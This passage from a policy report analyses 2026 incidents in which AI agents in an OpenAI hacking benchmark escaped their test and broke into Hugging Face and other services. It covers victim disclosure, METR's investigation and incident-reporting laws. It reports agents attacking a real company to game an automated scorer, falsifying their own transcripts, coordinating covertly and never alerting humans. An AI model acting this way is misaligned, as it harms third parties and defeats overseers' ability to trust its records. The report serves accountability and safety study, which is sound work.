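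Anonymity also benefits the developer, because reporters cannot call a victim whose name they do not know. The public knows about the delay in reporting the false police tip and the number of visa applications, both unflattering to Anthropic, because the two agencies chose to speak. This is a good reason not to leave the decision about naming victims entirely to the developer, though it does not prove that Anthropic withheld names to protect itself.

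### Reasons for naming

The usual argument for naming an affected service is that its customers can then check their accounts. This is convincing when the platform itself was compromised, but most of Modal's customers had nothing to look for, and a general alarm would have wasted their time. Modal did give them useful advice in its statement, recommending that they require a login for anything they put on the public internet and limit what it can connect to. It could hardly have published that advice in connection with the incident if it had stayed anonymous.

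For Organization 1, naming the affected account would help more than naming the platform. The company may have many users, and almost all of them could do nothing with the platform's name, but people who had downloaded software from the account could check what they had if they knew which account it was. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of effects on Organization 1's data and systems beyond the use of that account. That is reassuring for the company, but the people who downloaded the software could still be affected.

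Naming affected services also lets outsiders test a developer's claims. Because the attack on Hugging Face was publicly known, researchers could search the platform's public data for traces of the agents. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, which they published, identifies more accounts that its contributors believe the agents used. Readers can also compare OpenAI's account of what happened at Modal with Modal's own, and both companies say the platform was sound. For the three other services, readers have only OpenAI's statement that it had "not seen evidence of broader impact".

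Without names, it is also hard to tell whether two reports concern the same event. The Record's *OpenAI says rogue agent behind Hugging Face hack broke into additional services* reported that OpenAI's July update had not named the four organisations, then covered Modal's statement separately, so readers could not tell whether the agents had reached four outside services or five. Reuters' source answered the question, though an anonymous source cannot settle it conclusively. Similarly, if one of Anthropic's unnamed organisations was also among those that OpenAI notified, anyone adding up the two companies' figures would count it twice.

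The investigators solved this problem by sharing exact identifiers in private. On 20 July, the Organization 1 account helped OpenAI and Hugging Face link their inquiries because it appeared in both. The case supports sharing names quickly among responders, but is weaker evidence for publishing them. However, the two companies were comparing findings partly because Hugging Face had published its disclosure four days earlier. Without that disclosure, OpenAI could not have recognised Hugging Face as a victim.

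### Breach notices and vulnerability reports

Ordinary cybersecurity has two established practices for deciding who learns a name and when, but neither quite fits these incidents. After a data breach, the organisation that held the data usually writes to the people affected, which identifies it to them, and some US states publish these letters. The intruder normally stays silent. In the 2026 incidents, the developer's own agent was the intruder, so the developer often knew more than the victim and wrote the report. Breach notification has no rule for a party in that position, but its underlying principle still applies. People whose data was taken should hear about it even if the organisation that lost it would rather they did not.

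Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a software flaw privately to its maker and publishing it later. The finder usually sets a deadline so that the maker cannot delay forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for such flaws, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they meet that deadline, users get another 30 days to install the fix. In 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces the maker and the product about a week after reporting a flaw but still withholds the technical details. A publisher can therefore release the name of an affected product separately from the details needed to attack it.

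OpenAI broadly followed this practice with Artifactory, and one of the flaws later received a number in the public catalogue that security teams use to identify vulnerabilities. The affected services had no disclosure deadline and no catalogue number. Part of the difference is justified, because products are named so that their users will install a fix, and an organisation that merely hosted a hijacked account has no fix to offer. But this does not explain why the services should remain unnamed indefinitely.

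### Between silence and a name

Under a fixed delay, adapted from the deadline for vulnerability reports, the developer would tell the affected organisation at once and publish its name after, say, 90 days, unless there was a stated reason to wait longer. OpenAI's responders were already dealing with the Organization 1 account on 20 July. Had OpenAI told the company that day, the period would have ended on 18 October. A deadline also helps when an organisation doesn't answer. Anthropic had made contact with only two of its three organisations when it published its July report, and a silent victim should not be able to block disclosure permanently. However, the rule would eventually expose small bystanders for little benefit, so a company whose platform an agent broke into is a better candidate for automatic naming than a hobbyist who left an application open.

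Naming affected organisations only with their consent is gentler on them, and roughly describes what happened in 2026. Modal, the Philadelphia police and the State Department made their own statements, while others remained unnamed. But organisations are more likely to agree to be named when the incident reflects well on them. Modal could show that its platform had held up. A company whose own systems had failed would have more to lose, although its customers would also have more need to know. A developer could reduce this bias by asking every affected organisation for consent and publishing how many refused and how many never replied.

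A developer could also name the affected services only to a regulator. Officials could then match reports from different developers, contact an organisation that had ignored an email, and ask a victim whether the developer's account was true, all without publicity for a blameless company. The public would have to trust officials to do this. People who had downloaded software from a hijacked account would not find out unless the regulator warned them, so confidential reporting works best alongside direct notification.

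The last option is to publish the type of service and a stable identifier in place of a name. The label "Organization 1" in the August report partly does this. It lets readers see that one account was used for storage, played a part in an attack on OpenAI's own network and then helped to connect the two investigations. The label does not work outside that report. The July update used no labels, so matching its four accounts takes guesswork, and another developer's "Organization 1" could be a different company. A neutral body would have to issue the identifiers for them to work across developers. They should be random, because anyone with a list of likely companies could check which one matched a code computed from its name.

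A useful entry would also state what the agents reached (a platform, an account or a public page), whether its owner knows about the incident, and why the name is missing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does something similar on a small scale. OpenAI had part of an agent's name removed, and a footnote marks the gap and gives intellectual property as the reason, so readers know that something is missing and can disagree with the reason.

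These options can be combined according to how far the agents got. If they compromised a platform, its customers need the name soon, and seeking the victim's consent should delay it by days, not months. If they compromised only an account on the platform, it is usually enough to tell the account's owner and the platform, publish an identifier, and publish the name only with the victim's consent, unless other people download from the account. OpenAI promised in July to notify "service owners", which does not make clear whether anyone told the account holders. For each of the two read-only accounts, it could have published a line giving the kind of service, the kind of data and whether the account holder knew, without making either company easier to identify.

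## What outside investigators can and cannot check

An affected service can confirm parts of a developer's account, as Modal did, but only those about its own systems. Someone independent has to read the developer's records to find out what the agents did elsewhere and why.

### What an investigation needs

The main evidence is the agents' transcripts. Server and network logs provide a separate record that can reveal a false or incomplete transcript. Investigators also need to talk to staff, because a log can show that an alert reached an engineer but not why the engineer let a test continue.

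Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get too little access to the model, too little information and too little time. Their paper is about testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, but the same limits apply after an incident. Investigators with access to the model can test an explanation through re-runs, as Anthropic did. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

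Investigators also need the right to choose the period they study, so they can trace a problem back to its start. A developer that chooses the period can leave out its early mistakes, deliberately or not. If the developer can veto publication, it can suppress an unwelcome finding without readers knowing, and even an unused veto may make investigators more cautious.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face breach. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. METR published their 91-page study on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report, which the investigators had not seen in advance.

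OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or cooperation, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI's security alert of 27 June fell within the period, but the decision to let the test continue was outside the scope, so the study cannot confirm or correct OpenAI's account of that decision, which may be the most embarrassing part of its report.

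The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which one did.

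The study also gives some information about the prompt, which OpenAI's report omitted. According to METR, the instructions allowed only one way of solving each task and warned that an agent using any other would fail. The agents were therefore knowingly breaking at least one rule. METR's summary of the instructions does not mention a rule against leaving the test environment, so it is still unclear how explicit OpenAI was about that.

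### What the first transcripts missed

During the first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later tested how complete this set was by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI ran a larger version of the check and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the activity.

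OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the first set, and the combined total was about 1,300. This time the investigators identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. That result supports coverage of at least about 95%, which fits METR's own estimate. The check is weaker evidence of coverage for agents that took part without using the main board, although METR's searches suggested that little communication happened elsewhere.

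In the larger set, the investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. There was clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. Every case they found was a small and obvious experiment, and the falsification seemed intended to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. But METR could not rule out more thorough falsification that left no trace. If the study had ended after two days as planned, its readers would not have known that the main evidence was partly unreliable.

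The natural way to check the transcripts would have been to compare them with separate logs. The investigators could ask OpenAI for more data, and often received it, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

The three investigators could not read all of the more than one thousand transcripts, most of which were extremely long, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and produced over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to check. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. The figure of 700 attackers also comes from an AI classifier's labels. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would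 have been a useful test, though OpenAI might have refused to show its transcripts to a competitor's system.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In its first statement, OpenAI said its models had gone looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and many of the agents had been given one of these.

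Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and hundreds of them attacked a real company to get around that check. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

The order of events is the best evidence for METR's conclusion. The agents already had the answers about two days before they began breaking into Hugging Face, so they had little reason to steal them there. By 10 July, most messages on the board were about ways to trick the scorer.

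The agents' stated motives are weaker evidence. An AI analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The two groups would be about equal if 15 of the agents in the first group belonged in the second. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they note that the motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want to see earlier attempts to learn about the scoring.

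The 100 agents were also joining an attack that others had started, and the first attackers may have had different reasons. The reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its behaviour, as Anthropic acknowledged when it revised its account of Claude.

METR is probably right about the main motive, but the evidence does not show that the agents had no interest in solutions. Forlini slightly overstated the case by writing that they "weren't attacking the site to uncover the cyber exam's answers." OpenAI's original explanation was incomplete, though it correctly identified the behaviour as cheating. The motive matters for prevention because removing the impossible tasks might have taken away the agents' main reason to attack, which better protection for the test's solutions would not have done.

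### Who decides what readers see

OpenAI agreed from the start to let METR describe the study's scope and terms, but it could remove any other non-public information. Since that covered almost everything the investigators had learned, OpenAI could have removed most of the study, but it allowed a long and unflattering account. It limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the study.

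OpenAI may also have influenced the study without asking for any particular change. METR depends on good relations with developers, and it admits that concern about discouraging them from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000.

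The investigators' views could also affect what they emphasise. One of them, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot". This is a reason to read the study's interpretations with some care, but less reason to doubt its counts, which OpenAI's staff could compare with the original data.

CrowdStrike, a security company, assisted OpenAI's lawyers. A security company hired in that way may see more of the computer systems than METR did, and is often better placed to establish how far an intruder got. But it works for the client, who usually decides whether anyone else may read the findings. Courts sometimes overrule the client. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security company's report on its data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned the work. Until a court orders OpenAI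 to disclose CrowdStrike's findings, or OpenAI volunteers them, the public can check little of CrowdStrike's work.

Anthropic announced broader terms for METR on 15 October, about five weeks after METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four hacking incidents. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish assessments of incidents without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions in certain categories, but that METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. The table compares these terms with those of three other METR projects.

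| METR project | What METR could see | What the developer could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face study at OpenAI, published 26 August | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with nine researchers | Any non-public information except the study's scope and terms |
| Review of part of an Anthropic risk report, published 20 October | The internal risk report | The whole review or any part of it |
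| Study of Anthropic's research speed, published 5 November | Sensitive internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information |
| Team inside Anthropic, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |

The formal terms are a poor guide to how much a company will withhold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the strictest terms in the table, but Anthropic made no redactions. In the November study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe much of what was missing, but readers had to take much on trust.

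Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. This argument is weaker for most incident reports, because an account of what an agent did on someone else's server reveals little about how to train a better model.

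The October terms protect fewer kinds of information, but the exception for legally privileged material could still be important. If a developer investigates an incident through its lawyers, as OpenAI did, some of the most useful internal findings may be privileged. METR could report that Anthropic had withheld something, but not what it was.

The size of METR's team is another limit. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is right that such a small team cannot vouch for the whole company. But three people learned a great deal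 about one incident in six days, so a small team may do better with a narrow question and complete data than with general access.

Developers also have a legitimate security reason to restrict access, because outside investigators can be attacked. METR's *Updates* page mentions two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Having investigators work on the developer's own computers, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did, reduces this risk without restricting what investigators can read.

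### METR's 44 incidents

A study of one breach cannot show how often agents behave in similar ways. METR had begun to look at this before the summer, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies could act against their developers' interests. METR tested internal models and prepared a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the public report.

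After the Hugging Face breach, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, broken out of test environments or faked results. METR (2026) rates such incidents on two scales. The first measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and the second measures what it did to avoid detection. An agent that lies about unfinished work could score low on the first scale and high on the second.

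The 44 incidents show that the problem goes beyond one company or one faulty test, but they do not show how common it is. METR can list only cases that it has seen itself or that others have published or shared with it. A developer that searches thoroughly and shares what it finds will therefore seem to have more incidents than one that does neither. The total also gives no indication of how many agent runs had no incident.

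METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, it asks for broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR published these requests on 28 July, the day before it agreed on terms with OpenAI. The investigators could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

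Shutting the model down was a sensible way to contain it, but the shutdown also ruled out re-runs like Anthropic's. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. Since OpenAI encrypted the model, someone could perhaps still run it later under tight controls.

METR has since looked into one subject that the August study excluded. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. Their work is evidence about how well OpenAI might detect misbehaviour in future, but it cannot establish what the company's staff should have noticed in June.

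### Investigators with legal powers

METR can examine only what a developer agrees to show it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, can by contrast subpoena records, inspect wreckage and question witnesses. It decides what to examine and publishes its own conclusion about the probable cause. Manufacturers and airlines often contribute technical experts and may propose findings, but they cannot veto the board's report.

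A company under investigation by the NTSB also has some legal protection. People suing for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence, although they can use factual material its investigators collected. OpenAI had no equivalent protection when it opened its records to METR, which makes its decision to do so more notable.

The NTSB can also examine sensitive material without publishing all of it. US law forbids it to release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. An investigator of AI incidents could treat agents' reasoning the same way. Unlike in METR's agreement with OpenAI, the NTSB and the law determine what stays private, not the company.

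The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to study major cyber incidents, was in some ways closer to METR's position. Its members came from government and industry, and it could not compel companies to cooperate. It still published a harsh report in 2024 on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, calling the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had admitted to the board in November 2023 that a public post about the cause of the intrusion was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

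METR could not press OpenAI in the same way about the misleading sentence in the company's July statement on who had discovered the attack, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the agreed scope. A public body with a broader remit could have asked why the sentence was still there, even without subpoena power.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was also easy to abolish because it was created by executive order, whereas Congress established the NTSB by law. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the review board's members in January 2025, while they were studying Chinese intrusions into US telecommunications companies.

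Legal powers would not solve all the problems METR faced. A subpoena can produce only records that exist, and investigators must know what to ask for. In July, even Anthropic did not know that its search had missed some test sessions. Flight recorders are built to survive crashes, but some of the agents at OpenAI had altered the transcripts that investigators later used as evidence. A public investigator would need records that agents cannot change, and enough computing power to analyse them without relying on a model from the company under investigation.

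## What the law requires developers to report

The main laws that require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's AI Act, which comes with a voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose models. All four predate the Hugging Face breach. The governor of Illinois signed the most recent, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, three days before the agents' attack began. New York's and Illinois' laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so they can only be applied to the breach hypothetically.

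### The four laws compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10^25 operations |
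| Reportable incident | Certain deaths or injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Probably much the same as in California | Same as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Discovery or a formal determination; accounts differ | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Under the code, awareness that the developer's model was involved |
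| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The state, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
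| What becomes public | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office | Yearly anonymised summary from 2029 | Nothing automatically |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The thresholds in the second row are numbers of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's figure is a tenth of the American one, so its rules cover more companies. California and Illinois require even small frontier developers to report incidents, but the fines in the table apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

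The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
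- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

California's definition has the same four parts. In both states, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly considered before final passage, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion. That text also contains the fines in the table.

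*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that an amendment of 27 March 2026 brought some key definitions in New York's law into line with California's SB 53 before the law was final. The bill that New York's legislature had passed in June 2025 was broader. It also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have fitted the Hugging Face breach much better.

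When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. A developer could be said to discover an incident when an engineer sees an alert, or only when the company understands what the alert means. Fifteen days from OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have ended on 12 July, while fifteen days from 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, would have ended on 4 August. Illinois' wording is more precise because its 72-hour period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.

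Early accounts of New York's law differ on when the 72-hour reporting period starts. According to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. According to Government Technology, it starts when the incident is discovered. Both accounts predate the final amendment. The difference matters because developers have a reason to delay the determination if it starts the reporting period.

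### Why the breach missed California's threshold

GovAI reported that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell short of the state's threshold. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains why. OpenAI clearly lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is physically injured, which did not happen here. The same condition rules out a report based on access to a model's weights. Nothing published about the breach suggests damage close to $1 billion, so it did not cause catastrophic harm either.

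Only the rule on deception could plausibly have applied. Someone arguing that OpenAI had to report could point to the transcripts that agents had falsified, and argue that the automated scorer the agents were apparently trying to fool was one of the company's controls. They could also argue that the exception for tests didn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. Finally, the agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the causes of catastrophe that the law lists.

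Each step is open to doubt. A scorer grades an agent's work, which may not count as monitoring the agent for misbehaviour. The known falsifications were small and obvious. The attack did limited damage, so it may be weak evidence that a billion-dollar attack has become much more likely, although an intrusion by several hundred cooperating agents is surely some evidence. The officials' conclusion is therefore defensible, but OpenAI could have filed a report under this rule in good faith. It might not have been able to do so in July, because the falsified transcripts came to light during METR's visits in August.

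SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have reported its own breach. The same definition of an incident applies to reports from developers and the public, but the state must review those from developers and can choose whether to review those from the public. According to the text of the law reproduced by CounselStack, either kind of report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use.

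Illinois' law uses the same definition, so it would have led to the same result if it had been in force. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had until about 23 July to report it, counting from the day it made the connection to Hugging Face. The result would probably have been the same under New York's law, and a shorter deadline matters only if the developer has to report.

### Why OpenAI reported the breach to the EU

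OpenAI did report the breach in Europe. A spokesman for the EU's executive, the European Commission, confirmed on 23 July that the Commission had received a notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have contacted the Commission by 21 July, within about a day of learning that its agents were responsible.

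Article 55 of the AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. The company must report these incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for such models. This duty covered the breach if a covered model was involved, the event was serious enough, and the exemption for research and testing did not apply.

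The best argument that the duty applied is that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Agents running on Sol were a small minority, but they broke into Hugging Face. If they had only watched, it would have been much harder to argue that Sol had caused anything.

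Whether the breach was serious is harder to establish from the Act alone. The breach killed nobody and did not disrupt a power grid or a hospital, and it does not clearly fit any of the other harms in the Act's definition. One could argue that it caused serious harm to property, because Hugging Face had to repair its systems, or that it infringed data-protection rights, because agents read some private data. Both arguments depend on how much harm occurred and whose data it was.

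The code of practice is clearer. It sets reporting deadlines for several kinds of serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches, and gives cyberattacks as an example of these. A developer has five days from learning that its model was involved in such a breach to make a first report. OpenAI's deadline was therefore 25 July. The limit for other incidents ranges from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

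OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary and is meant to help a company show that it complies with the Act. A developer that has not signed could argue that a cyberattack with limited damage does not meet the Act's own definition of a serious incident. The code may therefore have been a major reason for OpenAI's report, though the company has other reasons to stay on good terms with the AI Office.

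Fear of an immediate fine was probably not one of OpenAI's reasons for reporting. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it with fines until 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI reported. Reporting early had little downside, because the AI Office was about to gain the power to demand documents and access to models, and it would have read OpenAI's public statement within days anyway.

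### How a similar breach could escape the EU's rules

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the duty to report. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. He also says that the duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. His argument is reasonable for OpenAI's research prototype, which did most of the attacking and was never meant for release. But he treats the breach as the work of an unreleased model and does not discuss Sol.

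Sol's release date could also matter, because Sol came out in July, the month of the attack. If it reached the EU market only after the agents had finished, OpenAI could have claimed that it was also testing Sol before release.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If OpenAI had run the same test with the research prototype alone, about 95% of the agents would have been the same, and Hugging Face might have suffered almost the same damage. OpenAI could then have argued that no marketed model was involved and that the testing exemption applied. Whether the AI Office received a report would have depended on which models were in the test, which makes little difference to the victim.

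A good argument against such a broad exemption is that Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent on another company's servers has left the laboratory. But the Act's definition of real-world testing describes a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to update the law, because it was unclear how the exemption would apply to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test.

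A Commission official has taken the broader view, saying that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test environment and this affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which cites Euronews. One of the Act's introductory recitals supports this view, stating that providers should report serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". The code likewise covers a model's whole lifecycle. However, recitals guide the interpretation of a law, and neither they nor a voluntary code can create a duty that the law's articles do not contain.

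The Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models might narrow the gap further. They treat everything a developer builds from the same large initial training run, before or after release, as one model. An unreleased prototype that shares its initial training with a product could therefore count as the same model as that product. This reading would not cover a prototype trained from scratch. The EU's Court of Justice has not decided the question, so a careful developer would report, though one that preferred not to could reasonably argue that it did not have to.

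Developers can also avoid reporting an incident by deciding that it was not serious. In September, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the exploitation claims. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew of the episode and was in contact with OpenAI but had not received a formal incident report. OpenAI had not reported the German-language wiki case either.

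Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the word "serious" narrowly, and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The wiki case supports that suggestion, since the agents' edits created work for a moderator but hardly amounted to serious harm to property in the usual sense. RubyGems is harder to judge because the researchers say OpenAI's agents attacked a service on which many programmers depend, while OpenAI disputes their account and, if it is right, had little to report. Under the current rules, the company first decides for itself whether an incident must be reported, although it has the most to lose from a report.

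The AI Office has since asked for more information. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the episode as the first test of the Commission's new powers, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and that lawyers contested the Act's reach. Hardwareluxx reported more cautiously that the Commission had so far only requested information and had not found a violation. It was not publicly known whether the Commission had made a simple request or a formal decision, which has more legal force.

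By late November, the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It had also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The first question suggests that the incident reports it had received did not give a complete count. An information request can partly make up for a narrow reporting duty, but only if officials already know enough to ask. In the RubyGems case, they did because of independent researchers.

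### Near misses and the level of harm

The thresholds in all four laws exclude most near misses. The events that should have warned OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused no catastrophic damage. Under the American laws, OpenAI would have had to report them only if they fell under the narrow rule on deception. The EU's definition also requires actual harm, and the code mentions near misses mainly as supporting data for serious incident reports.

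Most of the other incidents disclosed in 2026 would also have been exempt from reporting in the United States. The Medicare breach, the false police tip and the visa applications caused no reported death or injury, and nothing suggests that any of them cost $1 billion. California must publish its first yearly summary in 2027. Unless developers have filed reports under the rule on deception, the summary could accurately record no critical safety incidents, even though AI agents broke into several companies and a government health portal during the year it covers.

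There are reasons to keep the threshold high. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, and an emergency office that receives hundreds of trivial reports could overlook a dangerous one. Over-reporting has happened with data breaches. In 2018, a few months after stricter EU privacy rules took effect, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said it was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches, and that around a third turned out not to need a report. But very few companies train frontier models, so there would be far fewer reports. An office could also ask for near misses in a short periodic list and keep the urgent deadline for serious cases.

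*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, and calls on California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, the present reporting threshold is too high, because events that cause little damage can still provide a lot of evidence. One of the paper's authors has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

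### Models in training and internal tests

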